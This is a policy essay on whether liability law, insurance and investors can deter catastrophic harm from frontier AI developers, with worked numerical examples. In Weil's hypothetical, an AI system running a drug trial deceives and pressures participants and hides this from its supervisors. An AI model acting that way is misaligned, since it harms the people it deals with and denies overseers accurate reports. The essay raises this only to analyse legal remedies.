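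Eight more states sued OpenAI on 14 October. Bernard and Hendrix found long identical passages in the complaints, which the same lawyers helped to write. Most of the allegations concern misleading safety claims and harm to children, but Iowa added a separate count about OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents. Nine state courts could now reach different conclusions about similar conduct, which increases the pressure on OpenAI to settle but may not give developers a clear standard of care. Some litigants seek court orders to change developers' conduct rather than damages, as Irreplaceable Education Fund does in its *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), filed against five developers after the Hugging Face breach.

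### California's AB 316 and European law

California's AB 316 bars the defence that an AI system acted autonomously. It is an AI-specific change to general law because it applies only in cases about AI. The maker of an older kind of automatic machine could still try the same defence, although it would probably fail.

AB 316 would make little difference in the hospital case, because the developer could still argue that the attacker's crime was the real cause. It would matter more if an AI agent had attacked the hospital without being told to, because the developer could not then treat the agent as an independent wrongdoer, as it might a human criminal. But the developer could still argue that nobody could have foreseen the agent's behaviour, and the dispute would again be about *P*.

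The European Union makes some claims easier. It abandoned a proposed AI Liability Directive in early 2025, as Kierans and colleagues note, so ordinary negligence claims still depend on each country's law. But its revised Product Liability Directive, which member states had until 9 December 2026 to write into national law, expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. Claimants do not have to prove negligence, and courts can order a company to disclose evidence. Courts can also presume that a product was defective if the company refuses or if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. The directive compensates only individuals, for harms such as death, injury, and damage to private property or data, so in the hospital case the patient's family could use it but the hospital could not. The family would still need to show that a model which followed a criminal's instructions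 was less safe than the public was entitled to expect.

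## Why damages deter catastrophes weakly

Even when claimants could win, the prospect of paying damages may not make a developer careful enough beforehand, especially if the possible harm is enormous. Economists usually approach this problem by comparing liability, which makes an injurer pay after an accident, with safety regulation, which sets requirements in advance. Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, identified four factors that determine which works better:

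- whether the company or the public authority knows more about the risk
- whether the company could pay in full for the harm
- whether anyone would sue it
- how much each system costs to run.

Shavell concluded that liability suits activities that cause ordinary accidents, but that activities that pose serious hazards to health or the environment also need direct constraints.

### Applying the four factors to frontier AI

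A developer can often judge better than an official which precautions are worth their cost, because it can see its unreleased models, training data and internal test results. This gives liability an advantage over regulation, since a company that expects to pay for accidents can choose its own methods, whereas a regulator may prescribe a test that wastes money or misses the danger. But developers, like regulators, cannot estimate the odds of a catastrophe well, and fear of lawsuits may discourage them from investigating.

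Liability is also usually cheaper to run than regulation, because courts act only after harm, while inspectors have to check companies whether or not anything goes wrong. Shavell (2012) showed in a simple model that this makes negligence law cheaper to enforce than regulation, and that courts should therefore examine conduct in more detail than regulators do. However, there are few frontier developers to inspect. Spending a hypothetical $30 million a year on each of six companies would total $180 million, which is small compared with the losses that concern people most.

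A bigger problem for liability is that victims may not sue. Van der Merwe and colleagues give the example of a criminal who uses AI to steal someone's bank login. The victim may never learn that AI was involved, let alone which company's model it was. When many people in several countries each lose a little, few have enough at stake to sue.

Liability is weakest against catastrophes, where a developer's ability to pay matters most. In *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, Shavell found that neither liability nor regulation alone produces the right amount of care, because regulators know too little and injurers may escape suit or be unable to pay in full. Using both is generally better. Without AI-specific regulation, frontier developers would face liability but very little safety regulation.

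### The judgment-proof problem

A company is judgment-proof if it cannot pay the full damages a court could award. Shavell (1986) showed in *The Judgment Proof Problem* that such a company treats any liability above its assets as if it were equal to them. For example, a person with $30,000 has no more financial reason to avoid a $100,000 judgment than a $30,000 one.

A large enough disaster would leave even very rich companies unable to pay the full damages. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) cites estimates that Hurricane Katrina caused $125 billion in damage and that the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion.

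Suppose a new model has a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing a $2 trillion loss, an eighth of that pandemic estimate. A precaution costing $200 million would halve the chance. It is worth $1 billion to society, five times its cost, because it removes a 1-in-2,000 chance of losing $2 trillion. The developer's own gain depends on how much it could lose and how likely a court is to hold it liable:

| Most the company could lose | Chance that it is held liable | Its expected gain from the precaution | Does it pay $200 million? |
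|---|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | 100 per cent | $50 million | No |
| $1 trillion | 100 per cent | $500 million | Yes |
| $1 trillion | 30 per cent | $150 million | No |

The developer buys this precaution only if *s*, its share of the loss, is more than 20 per cent. In the three cases *s* is 5, 50 and 15 per cent, so it is high enough only in the second. The $1 trillion company would buy the precaution only if it expected courts to hold it liable more than 40 per cent of the time.

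This arithmetic assumes that the company knows the probabilities, has no insurance and considers only its expected profit. It leaves out lost customers and the delay before payment. Shareholders normally cannot lose more than they invested, so the most the company could lose is its whole value to them. Executives who especially dread bankruptcy might buy the precaution even if it lowers expected profit. Fear of falling behind a rival might lead others to refuse a precaution that would raise expected profit.

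The example also assumes that the chance of being held liable after an accident is the same with or without the precaution. That fits strict liability but not negligence, under which reasonable care is a complete defence. Shavell therefore found that negligence can induce proper care from companies with somewhat less money than the harm they might cause. If courts required this precaution, buying it would remove all expected liability instead of half. The $1 trillion company with a 30 per cent chance of being held liable would then save $300 million in expected liability, so it would buy the precaution. The $100 billion company would save only $100 million, even if it were certain to be held liable, and would still not buy it.

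Negligence has this advantage only if developers can predict what will satisfy a court. Judges have not yet settled what reasonable care requires of a frontier developer, and the dispute over *P* in the Hand formula makes their answer hard to predict.

Limited assets also encourage companies to start projects that they should not start. Shavell's example is an electricity company with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions of dollars in losses. Releasing the AI model without the precaution would impose an expected loss of $2 billion, of which the $100 billion company would bear at most $100 million. If the release would earn it $500 million and benefit nobody else, the company would go ahead. Even with the precaution, the release would leave society worse off, because the remaining $1 billion of expected harm would exceed the $500 million gain.

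Damages deter a developer less if it cannot afford to pay them or might escape a lawsuit, but these problems need different remedies. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, propose analysing them separately. If a rich developer has a 30 per cent chance of being held liable for a $10 billion accident, raising the damages to about $33 billion would restore its incentive to be careful. Raising damages by the same proportion would achieve nothing for a $2 trillion accident, because ordinary damages would already take everything the company had.

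### Failures that more money would not fix

Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, acknowledges that a catastrophe could be so disruptive that the legal system no longer functioned. The threat of damages would not deter a company from risking such a catastrophe, because no court would be left to award them, though its executives would still fear for their own lives.

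When courts do survive, they are slow compared with AI development, so a company could release many models before a court decides whether releasing the first was negligent. Delay also lowers the present value of damages. Suppose the $1 trillion company is certain to be held liable but expects to pay ten years after the accident. If it discounts future costs by 10 per cent a year, its $500 million gain from the precaution shrinks to $193 million. That is less than the precaution costs, so the company won't take it unless courts add enough interest to the damages to make up the difference.

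Van der Merwe and colleagues add that most viable claims settle before judgment, so courts get few chances to clarify the law. They also point out that slow litigation can itself deter, because the threat of a long, expensive case can influence a company well before any verdict.

Other harms fall outside tort law because they don't correspond to a particular person's injury or damaged property. AI could interfere with an election or make public information less reliable without giving any one voter a claim. In a more indirect example from Weil, Meta releases a model openly, Chinese laboratories learn from it and catch up, and OpenAI responds by rushing out a system that causes harm. Meta's decision contributed to the harm, but no court would plausibly hold Meta liable.

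Finally, liability influences a developer only through the developer's own estimate of the risk. If the $1 trillion company believes the chance of disaster is 1 in 100,000 instead of 1 in 1,000, it expects the precaution to save it $5 million. If it believes there is no risk, it expects to save nothing, however large the damages or certain the lawsuit. Van der Merwe and colleagues compare this to the winner's curse, in which the bidder who most overestimates an item's value wins the auction. The company most eager to release a powerful model may be the one that most underestimates its dangers.

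How much a developer's optimism about risk weakens deterrence depends on the liability rule. Franzoni (2021), in *Efficient liability law when parties genuinely disagree*, shows that precautions reflect the injurer's beliefs under strict liability and the victim's beliefs under negligence. When the injurer is more optimistic than the victim, Franzoni's model favours strict liability with damages larger than the harm. Such damages could correct for a developer that moderately underestimates the risk of a small accident. But they will not influence a developer that sees no risk, and increasing them has no effect once they exceed what the company can pay.

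### Weil against van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung

Given these weaknesses, legal scholars disagree about what role liability should have. Van der Merwe and colleagues give tort law an "important, albeit subsidiary" role. They think it could fill the gap until governments regulate frontier AI, and reinforce the rules afterwards. They like that tort law can adapt case by case, and think an industry would find it harder to capture many courts than one agency. But if they had to choose between tort law and regulation, they would probably choose regulation.

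Weil would make liability the main policy and use others to fill its gaps. On this view, the basic problem with frontier AI is an externality, which liability addresses directly. Officials could tax the risk instead, but they cannot measure the danger a particular decision adds the way they can measure a ton of carbon dioxide. Actual harm from AI, however, will often be traceable to a particular system and its developer.

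Both sides agree that existing tort law does too little to deter very large harms, but they disagree about whether legal reform could fix this. Van der Merwe and colleagues treat a company's limited resources as a reason to add regulation. Weil would make developers pay before a catastrophe happens, through damages for smaller accidents that could easily have been much worse. This would deter developers only if such accidents were common enough that they expected to pay for them.

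Van der Merwe and colleagues doubt that judges and juries have the technical expertise to assess whether a developer took enough care, and want rules that require important precautions from every company, whatever it thinks of its own models. Weil replies that no regulator can write rules that guarantee arbitrarily capable AI is safe, because nobody knows how to make it safe. Weil argues that strict liability would reward developers for finding new ways to do so, and that a jury would have the advantage of knowing how a particular system had failed.

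Van der Merwe and colleagues worry that strict liability could discourage useful AI development, which also benefits people who do not pay for it, but Weil would subsidize developers for those benefits and still make them pay for harm. Weil also expects developers facing liability to look first for precautions that preserve most of a model's usefulness.

Rules can be useful even though Weil is right that they cannot guarantee safety while the science is unsettled. For example, a requirement to monitor agents during testing could prevent some accidents even if nobody knows how to make the agents reliable. Weil is more persuasive about the search for new methods, since a company that only has to follow a rule has little reason to improve on it.

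The dispute matters less for assessing the baseline, because Weil is defending a reformed liability system. Weil wants legislators to establish strict liability and larger damages before a disaster, and warns that the argument should not be read as a case for leaving this to judges. Neither side thinks current tort law can control catastrophic risk.

### Punitive damages for near misses

Scholars and campaigners have proposed several ways to make damages a stronger deterrent, but each needs a new statute or a court ruling that departs from existing doctrine. The proposals therefore fall outside the baseline, though they help show what the baseline lacks.

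Weil's main proposal is to extend punitive damages, which courts award on top of compensation, so that a developer pays for the risk of a catastrophe while it still has the money. In Weil's example, an AI system running a clinical trial of a risky drug deceives and pressures people into taking part, and hides this from its supervisors. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, or $10 million in total. The jury also finds that deploying the system created a 0.2 per cent chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected cost of that risk is $2 billion, which would be divided among the participants, giving each $20 million in punitive damages on top of compensation.

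Current law makes large punitive damages hard to win in AI cases. They normally require malice or recklessness, which claimants could rarely prove. Judges are also reluctant to award punitive damages that are a large multiple of the compensation, and in Weil's example the ratio is 200 to 1. In 2003 the US Supreme Court said that few awards with a ratio of ten to one or more would satisfy the constitutional right to due process. State courts and legislatures could relax the recklessness requirement, but they could not remove that constitutional limit.

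The size of the award would also depend on the chance of catastrophe, which nobody can estimate well. Punitive damages would be $200 million if the jury put that chance at 0.02 per cent, and $20 billion if it chose 2 per cent. Weil answers, correctly, that every policy for reducing AI risk depends at least implicitly on such an estimate, but some policies need less precision. An inexpensive containment test may be worthwhile at either probability, while the award changes a hundredfold.

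Weil's $2 billion would also be too little if near misses were uncommon. Suppose only one in ten deployments as risky as this one led to a successful lawsuit. A developer deciding whether to deploy would then expect to pay $200 million in punitive damages for a risk that costs society $2 billion. Restoring the full incentive would require a $20 billion award, which some developers could not pay.

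Weil concedes that the proposal works badly if developers expect few such warnings before a catastrophe. It also fails if the cheapest ways of preventing small accidents do little to prevent large ones. For example, a developer might train a model not to deceive trial participants without stopping it from deceiving people when more is at stake. Weil sees no strong reason to expect either problem, but there is little evidence against them.

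### Shared liability among developers

Friedman proposes that when one frontier developer cannot pay for a catastrophe, the others should have to cover the rest. The proposal is based on American guaranty associations, through which insurers help pay the claims of an insolvent competitor. A formula would set each developer's share according to its risk, using measures such as computing power, number of parameters and revenue from AI.

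In the worked example, if the $100 billion company caused the $2 trillion loss, its competitors would owe $1.9 trillion. Assuming they could pay, halving the 1-in-1,000 risk would save them an expected $950 million. They would therefore have good reason to press that company to take the $200 million precaution, or even to pay for it themselves. Friedman expects developers to monitor one another, agree on safety practices and share tools for detecting dangerous behaviour.

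One objection to making competitors pay for part of the damage is that a developer might take more risks. Friedman's simplest answer is to make competitors pay only after the responsible company has run out of money. That company would then be no better protected than under current law, where victims bear the unpaid loss. But Friedman also suggests exceptions for a developer whose collapse would set back safety work, and the prospect of rescue could weaken the incentive to avoid risk.

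Shared liability makes more money available for damages but does not help plaintiffs prove a case. As Friedman acknowledges, competitors have little to fear if courts rarely hold the first company liable. Even the whole industry might not be able to pay for another $16 trillion pandemic. The formula for dividing the bill would have the same weaknesses as other measurable proxies for danger. If it were inaccurate, it would charge some careful companies too much and some reckless ones too little.

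### A strict liability bill

In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from advanced AI, published model legislation for lawmakers to adopt. The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) would make frontier developers strictly liable when their models cause at least one of the following, either in a single event or over 12 months:

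- more than 100 deaths
- more than 500 serious injuries
- more than $1 billion in property damage
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure.

The bill covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations and powerful enough to cause catastrophic harm. Victims would not have to prove negligence or a defect. If several frontier developers contributed to a model, a victim could recover the full amount from any of them, and the developers would divide the cost among themselves. A company that released a model's weights would be liable for five years for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes involving the model or its derivatives. Developers could not use contracts to shift liability to smaller businesses.

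These provisions would mainly make courts more likely to hold the developer liable. If the chance of liability rose from 30 to 80 per cent, the $1 trillion company's gain from the precaution would rise from $150 million to $400 million, and the company would buy the precaution. The $100 billion company would gain only $40 million and would still decline. The bill's key provisions do not require developers to hold a minimum amount of money or buy insurance, so much of the judgment-proof problem would remain.

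### Shavell's remedies

General law already includes some of the responses that Shavell considered for injurers who cannot pay. Companies are generally liable for wrongs that their employees commit at work, but this does not help when the company itself cannot pay. Criminal punishment can still deter in that case, because an executive can fear prison even when the company has little left to lose. However, prosecutors usually have to prove that a particular person acted with intent, recklessness or serious negligence, which is difficult when many employees contributed to a decision.

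A legislature could instead require developers to hold enough assets to pay for the harm they might cause. A $2 trillion minimum would exclude nearly every company, including some that could easily afford the expected cost of the risk, which in the example is $2 billion, or $1 billion with the precaution.

Compulsory insurance would let a company pay for the expected harm through its premiums without first saving enough to cover the worst case. Weil would require more cover for models with more dangerous capabilities, so a developer would have to convince an insurer, not just itself, that its model is safe. But Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, found that such requirements tend to improve care only when insurers can observe it. When they cannot, a reckless developer pays the same premium as a careful one, and being insured gives it less reason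 to prevent accidents.

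## Insurers: pricing risk or refusing it

An insurer has its own money at stake, so if it can observe how careful its customers are, it has a reason to demand precautions that no official has ordered. This requires no AI statute, so voluntary insurance is part of the baseline.

### How an insurer can make a company safer

Before an insurer sells a company a policy, its underwriter asks how the company operates, then decides whether to cover it and at what price. The underwriter can charge less if the company takes precautions. The policy can also set conditions, such as keeping sprinklers in working order, and the insurer may refuse to pay a claim if the company doesn't meet them. Some insurers send inspectors. An insurer handles claims from many customers, so it can learn sooner than any one of them which precautions work.

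Suppose a company has a 2 per cent chance each year of causing a $100 million loss. The expected loss is $2 million, and an insurer might charge $2.5 million to allow for its own costs and profit. A precaution costing $300,000 a year would halve the risk. If the insurer can verify the precaution, it can cut the premium by $1 million, which leaves the company $700,000 better off. If the insurer cannot verify it, the premium stays the same and the company has no financial reason to take the precaution, a problem economists call moral hazard.

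Insurers can also raise standards for businesses they don't insure. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, gives the example of the National Fire Protection Association. Fire insurers founded it in 1896, and state and local governments still write its model codes into law. Car insurers have funded the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety since 1959, and its crash-test ratings have influenced how manufacturers design cars.

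### Whether frontier AI is insurable

Insurers need data on past losses to estimate future ones. They also need losses that mostly affect customers independently, a limit on the largest possible loss, and buyers who want the cover. Frontier AI meets the first three conditions poorly, and developers want cover for only some of the harm they could cause.

Tracey-Lee Kus of the insurance broker Aon told a conference in April 2026 that cyber insurers base their prices on past claims and sell 12-month policies, according to Insurance Times. Frontier models can change several times in that period, and the accidents that cause most concern have never happened. The smaller losses vary too widely to provide a useful average. CSIS compares the 812 Canadian dollars that Air Canada paid over its chatbot's false answer with the $1.5 billion that Anthropic agreed to pay authors over copyright. Insurers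 also cannot easily test the strongest models, because developers restrict access. The reinsurance broker Gallagher Re concluded in June 2026 that this leaves insurers to "price uncertainty rather than risk".

Independence matters because it makes an insurer's total losses predictable. If an insurer covers 1,000 businesses, each with a 1 per cent chance a year of an independent $10 million loss, it can expect about ten claims a year, or $100 million, and will see more than 20 claims less than once in 500 years. If all 1,000 businesses instead use the same AI model, which has a 1 per cent chance a year of failing everywhere at once, the expected loss is still $100 million a year, but the insurer owes $10 billion in a year when the model fails. The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies* reports that Aon's Kevin Kalinich said the industry could handle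 a single $400 million loss but not 1,000 or 10,000 claims from one AI provider's mistake.

An insurer can limit its losses by capping what a policy pays, but the cap also limits how much the insurer will spend on prevention. An inspection that would remove a 1 per cent chance of a $2 trillion disaster is worth $20 billion to society but only $500,000 to an insurer whose policy pays at most $50 million.

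Businesses that use AI want cover for its risks. The Geneva Association, an insurance think tank, surveyed 600 people who buy insurance for companies in six countries. CSIS reports that more than 90 per cent wanted cover for AI risks, and more than two-thirds would pay at least 10 per cent more for it. Developers want cover for lawsuits they could afford to lose, but have little reason to insure against harm far beyond their assets. In the earlier $2 trillion example, full cover would cost at least $2 billion, which is at least 20 times what the $100 billion company itself expects to lose, so it would not buy the policy.

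The Geneva Association also tested generative AI against nine criteria insurers commonly use to judge whether a risk is insurable. Generative AI failed three outright and clearly passed only one. One failure was information asymmetry, meaning customers know far more about their own use of AI than insurers do. CSIS considers this the most fundamental problem because it stops insurers from rewarding careful customers.

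### Boilers, reactors and computer networks

Steam boilers were well suited to insurance. In the nineteenth century they exploded often enough for engineers to learn why, and one explosion rarely caused another elsewhere. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company opened in Connecticut in 1866, a year after the boilers of the steamboat *Sultana* exploded and more than a thousand people died. Its inspectors examined customers' boilers and told the owners what to repair. The company spent much of its premium income on these inspections because preventing explosions was cheaper than paying for them.

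Even with insurance available, boilers needed safety laws, because owners could decline to buy it and fatal explosions continued. After an explosion killed 58 people at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, in 1905, the state made safety rules for boilers compulsory. Engineers then wrote a national code with insurers' help, and many states adopted it.

Losses from nuclear power had no natural limit, and private insurers would not cover the worst possible accidents, so Congress capped what operators could owe in the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. Under the present version, an operator must buy about $500 million of private insurance for each site. If an accident costs more, the owners of all American reactors contribute up to roughly $160 million per reactor. The industry's total liability is capped at about $16 billion.

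Nuclear insurers inspect plants, and owners share the cost of accidents, which adds a financial motive to the peer pressure they already face through INPO. But operators pay no premium for damage above the cap, which weakens their incentive to prevent the largest accidents. Because the plants are also regulated, it is hard to tell how much insurance has contributed to safety, as it is with INPO.

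CSIS doubts that this system would transfer easily to AI. Roughly a hundred reactors stand at known sites under a single regulator, whereas one faulty AI model could cause losses at thousands of businesses. This is a good objection to a scheme for all AI users, but a weaker one to a scheme for frontier developers, who are fewer than reactors and just as easy to identify. Either scheme would need a new statute, so both fall outside the baseline.

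Cyber insurance is the closest precedent, and people disagree about whether it worked. Insurers send applicants long questionnaires about their security and charge less for good safeguards. *Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management*, an opinion article on the OECD's AI policy website, credits these practices with raising standards across many companies.

Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff were much more critical in a 2025 study that CSIS summarises. They found that cyber insurers competed on price and breadth of cover instead of demanding better security. Insurers set shallow security requirements and enforced them inconsistently. By routinely reimbursing ransom payments, they may even have helped to finance the criminals attacking their customers. These findings are stronger evidence than the existence of questionnaires, because a company can fill in a form without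 becoming more secure.

Poor data was part of the problem. The Institute for Law & AI explains that organisations did not have to report most cyber incidents other than breaches of personal data. Many kept quiet for fear of lawsuits and bad publicity, so insurers could not tell how often attacks happened or what they cost. AI developers have the same reasons to keep quiet about failed tests.

### The exclusions of 2025 and 2026

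Most of the AI insurance market serves businesses that use AI, such as a bank with a customer-service chatbot. Until recently, these businesses relied on policies that neither explicitly covered nor excluded AI losses, which insurers call "silent" cover. Jones Day's *AEye on Coverage* (2026) explains that a general liability policy might pay if an AI system's mistake injured someone, while policies that protect directors might cover claims that a company exaggerated what its AI could do.

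In November 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked American regulators to let them exclude AI risks from corporate policies. Berkley's proposed exclusion applied to "any actual or alleged use" of AI. CSIS points out that a company could therefore lose its cover merely because a plaintiff mentioned AI in a lawsuit. AIG said it had no current plans to use its exclusion.

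Standard exclusions became available in January 2026 from the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which writes policy forms for much of the American industry. Its parent company, Verisk, described them to Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026):

- CG 40 47 removes bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", which includes defamation, from a general liability policy when the harm arises from generative AI.
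- CG 40 48 removes only personal and advertising injury.
- CG 35 08 removes bodily injury and property damage from cover for a company's products and completed work.

The forms' definition of generative AI includes any trained model that can create "content or responses", including code, according to *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, from Big I, a trade association for insurance agents. This definition would therefore cover the main products of every frontier developer. In July 2026 Verisk confirmed that it was also drafting exclusions for AI agents.

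State regulators approved more than 80 per cent of requests by large insurers' subsidiaries to exclude AI damages, according to a 23 April 2026 report in The Information, a technology news site. CSIS and PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In* both repeat the figure, which is a share of requests, not of policies. CSIS adds that more than 60 insurers filed for exclusions in 2026.

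Nobody has published a reliable count of how many policies now contain AI exclusions. Joe Lam, who helped write the ISO forms, told Insurance Journal in July that he did not know how many insurers were adopting them. Most insurers' policies still did not mention AI in September, according to Rosanes (2026), in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*. By November, Erin Kenneally, whose company sells evidence about AI risks to underwriters, was warning that many businesses had lost cover without knowing it (Hinton, 2026, *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover*). Both accounts could be right, since exclusions usually take effect when a policy comes up for renewal.

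Insurers can also narrow cover without excluding AI altogether. Chubb agreed to cover some AI incidents but not events that could affect many customers at once, as Tom's Hardware's *Insurers move to limit AI liability as multi-billion dollar risks emerge* reports. The customer is covered for an isolated chatbot mistake but not for a failure of the underlying model. Courts may take years to decide what such clauses mean. The drug company Merck and its insurers fought over whether an exclusion for acts of war applied to a 2017 cyberattack, and settled the $1.4 billion dispute only in January 2024.

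### Specialist policies

Some insurers see the gap as an opportunity. PYMNTS, citing The Information, reports that Munich Re and several start-ups sell separate AI policies with limits of $2 million to $50 million. Premiums range from a few hundred dollars a year to several hundred thousand. According to CSIS, Armilla offers up to $25 million per customer, and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) up to $50 million.

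These insurers differ greatly in how closely they examine customers. AIUC comes nearest to the boiler model. It requires customers to obtain a certificate under its own safety standard for AI agents, and outside evaluators test them every quarter. Its customers include ElevenLabs, which develops AI voice models. The chief executive of Testudo, a start-up backed by Lloyd's of London, told Ross (2026) that the company could quote a price within an hour from high-level facts about the customer's business, its use of AI and its model provider. Those facts may be enough to price an ordinary lawsuit, but an hour is too short to check how a frontier developer contains its agents.

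Safety questions are not yet routine elsewhere in the industry. Panos Leledakis, who runs a training academy for insurance professionals, said in *How AI liability risks are challenging the insurance landscape* that some insurers were looking at customers' AI policies, access controls and staff training, but he could not confirm that any of this was a standard or decisive test. Insurers may also be asking the wrong questions if they borrow them from cyber insurance. Kenneally says that standard cyber controls did not help in 92 per cent of AI incidents, though her company would benefit if insurers looked for new controls.

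### What OpenAI and Anthropic have bought

Frontier developers have a harder time finding cover. In October 2025, the *Financial Times* article *Insurers balk at paying out huge settlements for claims against AI firms* reported that OpenAI had obtained up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks with Aon's help, according to people familiar with the policy. Another person familiar with it said the amount was much lower. All agreed that the cover fell far short of the company's potential losses in court. Kalinich said that insurers did not yet have enough capacity (money they were willing to put at risk) for companies that provide models.

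OpenAI therefore considered self-insurance, which means setting aside its own money for future claims. Stocktwits' *OpenAI, Anthropic Plan To Use Investor Funds To Settle Multibillion-Dollar Lawsuits* says OpenAI also considered creating a captive, an insurance company it would own. CSIS attributes this idea to Anthropic as well. A captive can help a company plan for losses. Unless it also buys cover from outside insurers, it adds no independent inspection, because the developer is insuring itself.

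Anthropic's insurance did not fully cover its $1.5 billion copyright settlement, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026). In October 2026, the company told prospective shareholders that a single insurer, or even the whole industry, might lack the capacity or expertise to cover a catastrophic AI incident (EconoTimes, *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity*, 2026). It also warned that its existing policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" (Zeballos-Roig, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*, 2026).

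Developers' older policies may not help much either. In February 2026 a Delaware judge ruled that more than 20 of Meta's insurers had no duty to defend it against thousands of claims that it had designed its social media to be addictive. Families suing over chatbots make similar claims about negligent design, though the Meta case did not concern AI models.

The amounts available are tiny beside the $2 trillion loss in the earlier example:

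| Source of money | Amount | Share of a $2 trillion loss |
|---|---|---|
| Largest specialist policy described above | $50 million | 0.0025 per cent |
| OpenAI's reported cover for AI risks, at most | $300 million | 0.015 per cent |
| American nuclear industry's combined cover | About $16 billion | 0.8 per cent |
| Anthropic's money on hand | About $131 billion | 6.6 per cent |

The last figure comes from *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), which also puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. Much of Anthropic's money may therefore be unavailable to victims. But the company can easily pay for ordinary lawsuits without insurance, since $1.5 billion is little more than 1 per cent of what it has.

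### Exclusions as a warning or a withdrawal

CSIS thinks the exclusions mainly slow the use of AI. Many businesses will not do something they cannot insure, it argues, so insurers have become the most important regulators of AI use in America, and they are "regulating by withdrawal". The article on the OECD's website also treats the exclusions as a sign that insurers expect serious losses. It recommends that insurers cover AI if customers manage the risks well. CSIS would add shared incident data and licensed verifiers. Fathom, the nonprofit that developed the idea of licensed verifiers, sponsored the CSIS study.

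A slowdown in the use of AI could put pressure on developers, because customers who could not insure a model might demand a safer one. But a blanket exclusion applies equally to the safest and most dangerous models, so a developer gains nothing from making its own safer. Customers also have little bargaining power because there are so few frontier developers. OpenAI's standard business terms limit what it owes a customer to the previous 12 months of fees, except for intellectual-property claims. Most of the uninsured risk therefore stays with the customer.

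The exclusions have probably ended little actual inspection of AI risks, even if insurers are the one private party paid to do it. In a 2025 survey by the Lloyd's Market Association, insurers admitted that they collected little information about customers' use of AI. The reinsurance broker Lockton Re found in February 2026 that general liability insurers did not model or price AI risks at all. Customers with silent cover were therefore protected without being inspected, the combination most likely to encourage carelessness. Losing that cover may make some of them more careful, because they will have to pay for their own mistakes.

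The more serious loss is the chance for insurers to learn how to inspect. Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey, two leading scholars of insurance law, think that fears about insuring AI will prove exaggerated or unwarranted. They point out that existing policies already pay some AI claims, and they expect a separate market to develop, as it did for cyber risks. They are probably right about ordinary losses, such as those from a chatbot's false answer, which will soon produce plenty of claims for insurers to learn from. But the cyber market took about 20 years to mature, and even then, according to Schwarcz and Wolff, insurers did little to improve security. Insurers cannot learn about catastrophes in the same way, because they cannot wait for several to happen before setting a price.

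Even an insurer that learned to inspect frontier developers could restrain only those that bought its policies. Massachusetts made car insurance compulsory in 1927, and almost every other state eventually followed, so a dangerous driver cannot lawfully avoid high premiums by going uninsured. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, wants governments to require liability insurance for AI companies too, but that would take a new AI-specific law. Without one, a developer that dislikes an insurer's questions can decline the policy and keep training its models. The least careful developers would have the most reason to do so, because a well-informed insurer would charge them the most.

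## Investors, boards and company structure

Developers can decline insurance, but few can do without investors. Anthropic raised more than $81.3 billion when it first sold shares to the public in November 2026, at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, with valuation near $1.5 trillion* (2026). If investors had valued the company 5 per cent lower because they thought it careless, its owners would have been about $75 billion poorer on paper, 15 times what Facebook paid in 2019 for violating a privacy order. Founders and employees also own shares, so they would lose money too.

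Investors could therefore have a strong influence on safety, and they have several ways to use it:

| Channel | How it could work | What investors must know | What they must want |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price and terms of capital | They pay less for shares in a careless developer, or attach conditions to their money | Which developers are careless, and how much risk that adds | Safety enough to miss a popular investment if the developer refuses |
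| Votes | They pass resolutions or replace directors | What the board decided, and what it rejected | Safety enough to oppose managers who are making them money |
| Board seats | Their director questions managers and can vote to delay a release | Unreleased test results, which directors can ask to see | A director who would accept lower profits |
| Disclosure | They sue a company that misled them about a risk | What the company knew, and when | Compensation for a fall in the share price |
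| Suits against directors | They sue on the company's behalf over a danger that the board ignored | Which warnings reached the board | Money for the company, or better oversight |

Outside investors mostly lack this knowledge, because they see the same published test results as everyone else. Anthropic set aside up to 20 per cent of its offering for individual investors (Revell, 2026, *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO*), who are even less able than large funds to examine a frontier model.

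### What shareholders stand to lose

Even a well-informed shareholder has less reason than the public to want safety. Suppose a developer worth $1.5 trillion could delay a model for six months of extra testing, which would cost $30 billion and lower the chance of a $20 trillion catastrophe from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent. For society, the tests avert an expected loss of $100 billion. The shareholders can lose no more than their $1.5 trillion, so for them the tests avert an expected loss of only $7.5 billion, a quarter of what the delay costs, and they would prefer that the company release the model without the extra testing.

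Shareholders also gain when developers move quickly. *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) reports a Goldman Sachs forecast of more than $7 trillion in spending on AI over five years. Developers will have to outpace their competitors to earn a profit on that investment and justify valuations in the trillions.

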